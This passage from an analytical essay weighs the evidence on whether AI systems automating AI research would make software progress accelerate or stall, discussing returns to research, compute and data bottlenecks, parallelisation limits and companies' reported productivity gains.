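The choice of unit is harder to correct for, because the existing estimates measure how efficiently models are trained, not how efficiently they run. The distinction may not matter much for image recognition. Forethought cites OpenAI measurements in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months from 2012 to 2019 and running efficiency doubled every 15 months from 2012 to 2017.

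Forethought cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The price of running a model of a given ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021. If better software explained the whole fall in price, running efficiency would be growing more than twice as fast as training efficiency, and r in units of labour would be more than twice the usual estimates. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain some of the fall, although Forethought attributes most of it to software.

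If a company instead uses better training efficiency to train a more capable model, the conversion factor c depends on how much more research that model does. If r is 1.9, progress accelerates only if each doubling of training efficiency makes the model worth at least 44% more as a researcher. If r is 1.2, the minimum is 78%. Chan and colleagues assume 100%, and no one has established the real figure.

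These corrections don't obviously cancel out, and several are large enough to move r across the threshold. The central estimates make acceleration somewhat more likely than not if only labour limits research, but they are too weak to support a confident prediction either way. They therefore give no good reason to be confident in premise 3, which needs r to be below 1.

### The jump when AI takes over

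Even if r is below 1, progress could speed up greatly when AI takes over the research, because the workforce might suddenly become much larger. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that workforce from the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) that one company can produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models produced about 500,000 tokens per attempt. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers.

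Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, so their estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost about as much to run as today's models.

The effect of such a jump depends on r. Under Jones's equation, if the workforce suddenly becomes J times larger and then grows with A, progress stays faster than before the jump until A has risen by a factor of J^(r/(1−r)). If the workforce grows tenfold at the handover and r is 0.7, efficiency then takes longer and longer to double, but it rises more than 200-fold before progress slows to its old pace. If r is 0.38, the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's widest interval, efficiency rises only about fourfold before that happens.

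With a thousandfold jump, the same formula gives a rise of about 70-fold if r is 0.38 and ten-million-fold if r is 0.7. The larger figure is implausible, because it assumes that a thousand times as many researchers could all work productively at once and that the software could improve that much on the same chips. Even without such extreme numbers, someone who accepts premise 3 can still expect a long period of unusually fast progress, unless r is very low or the jump is small.

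Forethought estimates that AI software has recently been doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that the additional researchers might shorten this to a month or two. Its moderate case assumes a first doubling of one month and an r of 0.7. The next doublings would then take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about 30-fold in slightly under a year. Forethought very roughly likens this to the current growth in the capacity of the best AI systems from better software, better hardware and higher spending combined. Progress would be much slower in later years.

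After the handover, better software would also keep increasing the number of AI researchers. A study cited by Chan and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given level of performance with a language model has been falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If software alone cut costs that fast, the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would grow a hundredfold in eight months to two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The real growth in AI researchers would be slower, because part of the fall in price came from cheaper hardware.

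The jump could also be much smaller than the token calculation suggests. Forethought warns that the first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. If so, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people, about as many as AI companies already employ. Research effort would hardly increase when AI took over, and whether progress accelerated would depend on r from the start.

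## Limits set by computing power, data and time

The usual estimates of r favour acceleration only if labour alone limits research. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes chips, data and time. Experimental compute is the computing power a company uses for those tests, rather than to run AI researchers or train its final models. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, but it doesn't add chips. If a million researchers have to share the hardware that a few thousand used before, premise 3 could be true even with r above 1.

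### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A bakery can replace some of its bakers with a dough mixer, but hiring a hundred more bakers won't help much if it has only one oven. Economists often describe the range between these cases with the following formula:

pace of progress = (α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

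- L is research labour and K is experimental compute. Both equal 1 today, and so does the pace.
- α is how much labour matters at the start. If α is 0.5, 1% more labour makes progress about 0.5% faster.
- ρ (rho) is how easily one input replaces the other. Above 0 they are substitutes, and below 0 they are complements.

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed, the pace then approaches a maximum of (1 − α)^(1/ρ). *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) gives an example with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2. The maximum is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even unlimited AI labour would make progress only about 30 times as fast as today.

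The table shows how many times faster progress becomes for different values of ρ, with α at 0.5.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no maximum |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

These limits restrict the speed of progress but not the level AI can reach. Once extra labour stops helping, research effort stays constant. In Jones's equation, progress then slows as it would with a fixed human workforce, but from a faster starting rate. With β at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, a fixed human workforce takes 384 years to double efficiency ten times. Ten doublings take 12 years at 32 times that speed, and 68 years at 5.7 times. Strong complementarity therefore supports premise 3, because progress eventually slows, but it produces a practical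 plateau only if the maximum speed is low or β is high.

### How low is the maximum?

Researchers at Epoch AI used a measurement from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that such a bottleneck could end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson could not reproduce that figure, but he agrees that this ρ would limit progress to about six times its current speed. He reports that estimates of ρ from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed between 2 and 100 times today's.

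Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by only about a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Bottlenecks look weaker in estimates over longer periods, possibly because firms eventually reorganise to make use of the extra workers, which fast-thinking AI researchers might do within weeks.

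He also finds a maximum below 10 implausible, because unlimited researchers using today's chips could choose better ideas, run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and speed up every piece of code. This is an informed guess, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that the formula's answer depends on the starting point. For a company with today's chips and a single employee who thinks ten times slower than normal, the same formula with the same ρ would imply that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues could make the company only a few times faster. Real AI companies are already much faster than this predicted maximum.

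The 30-fold figure is only an illustration, because it depends on the starting point. The formula represents the starting point with α, which Davidson sets at 0.5 without measuring it. With ρ at −0.2, raising α to 0.8 increases the maximum speed from 32-fold to about 3,000-fold, and lowering α to 0.2 reduces it to 3-fold.

Greenblatt also points out that the compute available for experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If the two are strong complements, then either compute was so scarce at the start that extra researchers would have been nearly useless, or labour is now the scarce input and adding AI researchers would help a great deal.

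Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He says the difference between these values would hardly matter until labour had grown about 100,000-fold, but the table shows a threefold difference in speed after only a thousandfold increase. Even with limited compute, he puts the chance of a very large software explosion at 10% to 40%. By this he means that, within a year and without new hardware, software improves enough to have the same effect on training as 100,000 times more compute.

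### Evidence from AI companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other in AI research itself, using data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If compute and labour are substitutes, a company should respond by buying so much more compute per researcher that compute takes a larger share of its budget. If they are complements, that share should fall.

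Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that AI labour could replace compute fairly easily.

Their second specification assumes that research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. These experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but zero is well within the margin of error and would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

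Whitfill and Wu prefer the second specification, but because of problems with the data, they changed their minds only modestly. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so they applied the ratio of research to training compute reported for OpenAI in 2024 to every company and year. In the second specification, this practically assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did.

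The past may also be a poor guide to automated research on a fixed stock of chips. Companies could not keep enlarging their training runs, so experiments would not have to keep growing either. If training a model of a given ability became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Davidson adds that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This suggests that large experiments were not the only bottleneck, although staff and the number of medium-sized experiments grew rapidly over the same years and may have made up for the decline.

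### Estimates of r corrected for compute

Ho and Whitfill made the most direct attempt to include experimental compute in r. They used figures for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025, when its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They assumed that training efficiency grew threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it made up roughly that share of the research budget. Under these assumptions, r is about 0.96 when both inputs grow together.

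But automation supplies only labour, which has a third of the weight, so the r that determines whether progress accelerates is only a third as large, or about 0.3. The same correction lowers the central estimates based on publication data from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. These lower values are the best quantitative support for premise 3.

The correction may overstate r because it sets ρ at 0, which means that adding labour always helps. A negative ρ would give a lower r. But the correction may also understate r, because it assumes that better software doesn't reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs double and no correction is needed. If the number of experiments rises by only 41% with each doubling, the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.8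 and 1.3.

The truth probably lies between the extremes. As training becomes more efficient, an experiment on a model of fixed ability needs less computing power, but an experiment that must be nearly as large as the largest training run does not. Experiments depend mostly on how efficiently models can be trained, while AI systems doing research depend on how efficiently trained models run. These efficiencies may improve at different rates. If experiments and AI research labor are strong complements, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other, the efficiency that improves more slowly will eventually limit the pace of research.

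Even if r is well below 1 after the correction, a sudden increase in labour could still speed up progress for a time. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, a thousandfold larger workforce increases research effort only tenfold. Even so, if the corrected r is 0.4, progress stays faster than before automation until efficiency has risen about a hundredfold.

### Algorithms that need large scale

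How much researchers can shrink experiments depends on whether small tests reveal the most valuable ideas. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab divided improvements into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*).

Researchers tested several algorithmic improvements on a model with 165 million parameters, about a tenth the size of the full GPT-2. They estimated how much more compute the model would have needed to predict text equally well without each one. Without the three that help at every scale, it would have needed about 3.5 times more compute. By contrast, Josephson credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain in large models, and attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from algorithms to improvements that depend on scale.

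The 99% comes almost entirely from the transformer and a few of its derivatives, so it is weak evidence of how often such ideas appear. The experiments were also small and covered only pre-training. Josephson's team classified many of the improvements from published work instead of testing them at several sizes.

An idea that is useful only at large scale may still be discoverable at small scale. Multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs, appeared in 2019 in tests on small models, where memory was not a major concern. Inventing it did not require a large computer, but its value became clear only as models grew. AI researchers with better theory might recognise the value of such ideas sooner.

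DeepSeek found major savings despite its limited hardware. Its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson notes that the most important of these savings work best at scale. He replies to Davidson that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is a lot of compute by the standards of a few years ago. A fixed stock of chips would still allow experiments of that size, but not a thousand times as many.

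### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, expects AI progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI will become central to AI research but thinks friction will cancel much of the gain.

First, Lambert argues that AI is best at the least important kind of research. An agent can run experiments continuously to lower a single measure of error, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from the last 1% to 3% of performance, which researchers have to gain without making the model worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about software that automatically searched for better neural network designs, but that software never changed his job.

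Second, adding agents has diminishing returns. A researcher with three or four agents gets much more done, but few people could usefully direct thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, and illustrates it with Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If 95% of a project can be divided among any number of workers and 5% must be done in sequence, adding workers can never make the project more than 20 times faster. Amdahl's law for this project is the formula for complements with ρ = −1 and α = 0.95.

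His third source of friction is that company executives decide who gets expensive hardware, and they are unlikely to give autonomous systems billions of dollars' worth of it.

Lambert's earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. AI products partly fit this idea. GPT-4 was a single trained model, but ChatGPT later added search, memory and the ability to run programs, and Lambert expects each change to matter less as the layers accumulate. Complexity can also grow faster than the number of components. Ten components have 45 possible pairwise interactions, and a hundred have 4,950, so a team may spend more and more of its time making sure that one improvement doesn't undo another.

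The complexity brake is a reason to expect β to be above zero, but it doesn't show that β exceeds λ. AI systems were already becoming more complicated during the years covered by the existing estimates of r, so those estimates include some of the effect. The brake would predict a stall only if it got stronger as systems grew, and nobody has measured whether it does. Lambert supports the brake with data showing that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, but these are weak evidence about the difficulty of improving AI.

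Greenblatt replied to the earlier essay, which responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automation makes AI research many times faster within a few years. He accepts that automating programming alone would have a limited effect, and guesses that it would make research about three times faster. But the scenario's larger speedups come from AI that surpasses the best people at the whole job, including the messy parts that Lambert describes. The listed weaknesses of current agents would not apply to such systems.

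Greenblatt says it is unclear how hard such systems would be to build. He expects that people with no AI help and a fixed amount of compute would need roughly three to ten years to get from automated programming to automated research. He thinks companies could train AI in research judgement, for example by rewarding it for correctly predicting the results of experiments. Executives would also have a reason to give successful AI researchers more compute, because the savings from cheaper software would soon exceed the cost of the research.

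This is a good answer to Lambert's first point if AI does come to match people across the whole job, and a partial answer to his third. It doesn't settle his second, because even researchers with excellent judgement can duplicate one another's work and wait for the same experiment to finish.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, states Lambert's first point mathematically. In the model, research consists of many complementary tasks, only some of which AI can do. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it gets from each chip both grow fast enough. Neither can replace the other, because more copies of a limited system can't do the tasks it fails at, and a system that can do everything achieves little if the company can run only a few copies.

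Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, with a threshold of 1. He estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both exceeded the threshold in 49% of his simulations. This suggests that the narrowness of current AI may be a smaller obstacle than slow efficiency gains. However, he measures the range of tasks by the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete half the time, and success on those may not carry over to Lambert's messier tasks. He also deliberately leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute, so the 49% doesn't account for the bottlenecks that Davidson and Josephson discuss.

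### How much research can happen at once

In Jones's equation, when λ is below 1, each extra researcher adds less than the last, but enough researchers can still produce any rate of progress. Trammell considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A factory that hired every engineer alive would not double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers would have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat.

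An AI company couldn't avoid these limits by testing every possible model at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers have to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment. Training is also partly sequential, since each step needs the result of the step before it. More chips allow more training runs at the same time, but there is a limit to how much they can shorten each run.

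Trammell therefore adds another quantity, which he calls parallelisation technology. It includes whatever helps researchers divide up work, coordinate and combine their results, such as simulators or software for managing teams of agents. Useful research effort is then limited either by the supply of researchers and equipment or by this technology, whichever is scarcer. There are three possible outcomes if r is above 1:

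- If parallelisation improves at least as fast as the supply of research inputs, progress accelerates as the usual model predicts.
- If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technology the research is improving, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but doesn't make it keep rising.

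None of these is a stall. If r is below 1, progress doesn't explode in Trammell's model either, so his argument weakens the case for acceleration without showing that progress would stop. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. He thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly, but he too worries that near-identical copies would have the same blind spots.

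Nobody has measured how quickly parallelisation improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Researchers could then see whether better coordination tools increase that size.

### The length of each round of improvement

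Improvements also take time to reach the next generation of AI researchers. Ord calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each round improves the AI. A loop that doubles AI's ability in one-month rounds has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two-month rounds, but half the generation time.

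Most models of self-improvement treat progress as continuous, which is why they can fit infinitely many doublings into a few years. Ord shows that when progress comes in rounds, ability can become infinite by a particular date only if the gains add up without limit and the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds that last 1 year, then a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on shorten fast enough, because they add up to 2 years, but the total grows without limit if they last 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on.

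In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described what could happen if AI took over the work of doubling computer speeds. Each doubling would make the AI researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, with infinitely many finished after four years. Real rounds of improvement can't become endlessly shorter, and Ord estimates that they range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for better pre-training, to decades for a successor to the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips. The shortest rounds change only a small part of the system, so he expects the improvements they can make to run out quickly.

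A minimum time for each round of self-improvement rules out infinite progress by a fixed date, but still allows extremely fast progress. If a round takes at least a month and each one doubles efficiency, efficiency can rise up to 4,096-fold a year. If each round adds 10%, it can rise about threefold a year, close to several estimates of the current pace. The growth rate could keep rising if later rounds achieved more than earlier ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly concludes that when research is very productive, the length of the development cycle limits how fast progress can accelerate. Progress stalls only if the gain from each round shrinks, which depends on how hard the problems are, not on how long each round takes.

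### Data

Chan and colleagues note that limits on data could also slow software progress. Lambert considers data the main source of algorithmic progress, and quotes a saying that machine learning has no new ideas, only new datasets. His team once found that a small set of instruction-following examples unexpectedly made a model better at mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that an optimiser could not have aimed for.

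AI labour can produce almost unlimited amounts of some kinds of data, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers. It is less able to produce records of events that haven't happened yet or knowledge that people have never written down. Ord lists such missing information as a possible limit on what a very intelligent system could learn to do. Data from slow physical processes complement research labour, much as experimental compute does. A million AI researchers would still have to wait a year for the results of a year-long medical trial, although they could then analyse them in an afternoon.

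### Whether these inputs can grow

All these calculations hold the stock of chips fixed, but companies have been expanding it quickly. If AI did all the labour, and compute for both AI researchers and experiments kept growing 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's spending did, efficiency growth would settle at about sixfold a year, up from threefold. Progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. If compute growth dropped to 30% a year, efficiency would grow by only about 44% a year. Both estimates use Ho and Whitfill's weights and their r of 0.96. Progress would not stall in either case, but both cases depend on continued investment in chips.

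AI could also help to supply those chips, by designing better ones or by making the economy rich enough to buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both effects. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for further research. If these two feedback loops together are stronger than diminishing returns, growth accelerates across the economy, even if software research alone could not cause this.

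In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. By Ord's reasoning, this can't literally happen, because factories and chip-making machines take time to build. The result also depends on a continuous model and on software research already being fully automated. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn it, provided that AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Lambert doubts something close to this condition.

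The wider economy could therefore remove the limits on computing power, but not as quickly as software can improve. A company's weak feedback loop may also be part of a stronger one, because companies learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that shared improvements can make progress self-sustaining across the industry even when no company could sustain it alone. The strength of these wider loops is still unknown. Cunningham and colleagues list two tasks for future research: estimating when progress becomes self-sustaining with economic feedback, and modelling software, hardware and data as separate sectors.

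## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so premise 3 can be checked roughly against experience. In the most direct test, a company would stop adding researchers and chips and see whether its AI systems could sustain the same pace of progress. No leading company has tried this, so economists have to estimate AI's contribution while other inputs are growing too.

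### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that measures each link in a feedback loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI systems 2% more capable, and that 1% more capable systems speed up research by 0.3%. The loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. The basic model has two loops:

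- Better algorithms change how hard it is to find the next improvement. In Jones's equation this loop has a strength of 1 − β, so it is below 1 whenever research gets harder.
- Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and these systems help to find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

Progress accelerates without outside help if the two loops' strengths add up to more than 1. With a β of 1, the first loop contributes nothing, so the core loop's strength has to exceed 1 by itself. In these terms, falling research productivity means that the first loop's strength is below 1, and premise 3 is that the core loop doesn't raise the total above 1.

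### The 15% threshold

To apply the test, Cunningham and colleagues need a measure of capability. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI systems into one score. One point is a small step, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models made by Anthropic. The calculation has three parts:

1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1. Research effort then has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows down.
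2. Across past models, doubling the computing power used for training raised the index by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
3. A gain of 4.5 points therefore has to double research effort. That works out at roughly 15% more effort per point, or nearer 17% if the gains compound from one point to the next.

Nobody has measured how much research effort a point adds, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with Claude Code, a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code with little supervision). Studies at the time had not shown that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times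 as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded.

At that rate, each doubling of efficiency increases research effort by about 48%, but the increase would need to be 100% for AI labour alone to offset the growing difficulty of research. This gives the core loop a strength of about 0.56, compared with the required 1. AI labour would then be offsetting more than half of the growing difficulty, and more staff and chips would have to offset the rest.

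Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and describe it as a first draft. The fourfold figure is the weakest part because the engineers estimated their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated it.

### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic and OpenAI have each measured how AI is changing their research and published the results. These are the only figures from inside the companies.

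Anthropic has created an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, meaning it did large pieces under close direction, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

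The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude finishes that work instantly while everything else takes as long as before, research is only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because Claude's work takes time too.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

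This is well below the engineers' fourfold estimate. One reason could be that the engineers were judging their own tasks, while research also includes waiting for experiments and checking results. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at the company. Another could be that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also criticises Anthropic for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI has automated all of it, so the lack of full autonomy offers limited reassurance.

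Some of Anthropic's evidence concerns judgement, which Nathan Lambert and others expect to be harder to automate than programming. Anthropic compared Claude with its human researchers on AI research decisions. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that AI contributes more than code, though picking the better option in a test is easier than running a research programme.

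### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the human staff worked. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

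If an hour of an agent's time were worth as much as an hour of a researcher's, this would make the workforce about four times as large, but it wouldn't make research four times as fast. With a third of the weight on labour, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction for experimental compute, research effort would rise about 1.6-fold. An hour of agent time could also be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

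The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI notes that this rise coincided with greater use of its coding agent, Codex, but that its computing power had also grown significantly. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

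### Comparing the estimates

The table puts all the reported gains on the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, assuming that each gain occurred over the same 16 points of the index and applied to all of research. Cunningham and colleagues collected the figures for two of the rows, one from a METR survey of technical workers and the other from Anthropic's count of how much code each engineer adds to its products per day.

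| Measure | Reported gain | Gain per index point | Strength of the core loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates (METR survey) | 1.4- to 2-fold | 2% to 4% | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Pace of research, according to Anthropic | less than 2-fold | less than 5% | less than 0.3 |
| Anthropic engineers' own estimates | 4-fold | 9% | 0.6 |
| Lines of code per Anthropic engineer | 8-fold | 14% | 0.8 |
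| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 12-fold | 15% to 17% | 1 |

None of the reported gains reaches the threshold, not even the gain in lines of code, which almost certainly overstates the effect on research. The loop looks even weaker if the gains apply only to human labour. Cunningham and colleagues point out that labour is only one part of research, so productivity in the whole process rises less than productivity in human tasks. If labour gets a third of the weight, the engineers' fourfold gain comes to about 3% per point.

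Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. The table gives limited support for that second claim, because Anthropic's own judgement of its pace implies that the loop has less than a third of the strength required.

However, the threshold could be lower than 15%. It depends on r, which is uncertain because the estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing are poor. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while effort triples, r is about 2.1. The threshold would then be 7% or 8% more research effort per point, which is below the estimate of 9%.

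The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is therefore now growing more than threefold a year, and efficiency growth has not sped up to match, r is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know how much companies spend on running agents and their efficiency figure comes from a 2024 study.

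The 9% is also an average, and they think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold improvement had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those 8 points would have raised research effort by about 19%. In that case, acceleration could already have begun without showing up in the average. To find out, companies would have to measure the effect of each new model separately, preferably in experiments that randomly assign researchers to work with the old model or the new one.

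### Agents working alone

Surveys and usage figures mostly describe people working with AI, but Premise 3 also depends on how much AI systems can discover by themselves when a company pays for more of them. A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe tested this on a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Based on interviews with human contributors, METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed took about $2,500 of human labour.

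The AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their returns then diminished much faster than people's did. Performance roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, including experiments. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where the agents quickly collect the fruit within reach and gain little from searching longer.

This is some of the best direct evidence for premise 3, because it shows diminishing returns to AI labour itself. It bears on the dispute over whether a thousand copies of a good researcher would accomplish as much as a thousand different researchers. But METR's curve for the agents comes from a single run on a single task. The experiment also varied spending on one AI system, not the system's capability, so a more capable model might find improvements that this one could not.

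### The steady rise of the capability index

If AI were greatly speeding up research, we might expect AI capabilities to improve faster and faster. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It had earlier found a rate of about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice the rate before then. So progress sped up in 2024, before coding agents were widely used, and its pace has been roughly steady since.

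Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch's index. On Anthropic's own version of the index, however, the model seems to represent about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more programming and agent tasks, and he would watch it more closely because those skills matter most for starting a feedback loop. That is reasonable, but one model's result doesn't establish a trend, and the jump could have causes other than AI's help with research.

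Another popular measure is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Without harder tasks, this measure can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

A real speed-up from AI could be hard to see in Epoch's index. Suppose growth in staff and chips triples research effort every year, and AI gradually doubles it on top of that over 18 months. If r is 1, efficiency growth would rise from threefold a year towards 4.8-fold. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, this would add only about 3 points to the index's yearly gain, and part of that would come with a delay. So the steady trend is evidence against a dramatic acceleration, but it is compatible with Anthropic's claim that its research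 is significantly faster.

The index also doesn't separate better software from larger training runs. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which by the same conversion adds about 10 points a year. Threefold annual growth in efficiency adds another 7. The total of 17 is somewhat above the 14 that Epoch AI measured, but the split suggests that more than half of the progress came from computing power.

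The balance between compute and efficiency may have changed recently. Ho observed in early 2026 that training compute had grown little over the previous year. If compute only doubled in a year and the index still rose by 14 points, efficiency must have grown more than fourfold. In that case, software progress could be accelerating even while capabilities improve at a steady rate.

### If outside inputs stopped growing

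We would expect a steady trend like this one if research productivity were falling and companies were making up for it with more people, chips and money, as the chip industry did for decades. The trend shows no sign of a ceiling so far, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely for this reason. But progress towards a ceiling can look exponential for a long time, as in the logistic example.

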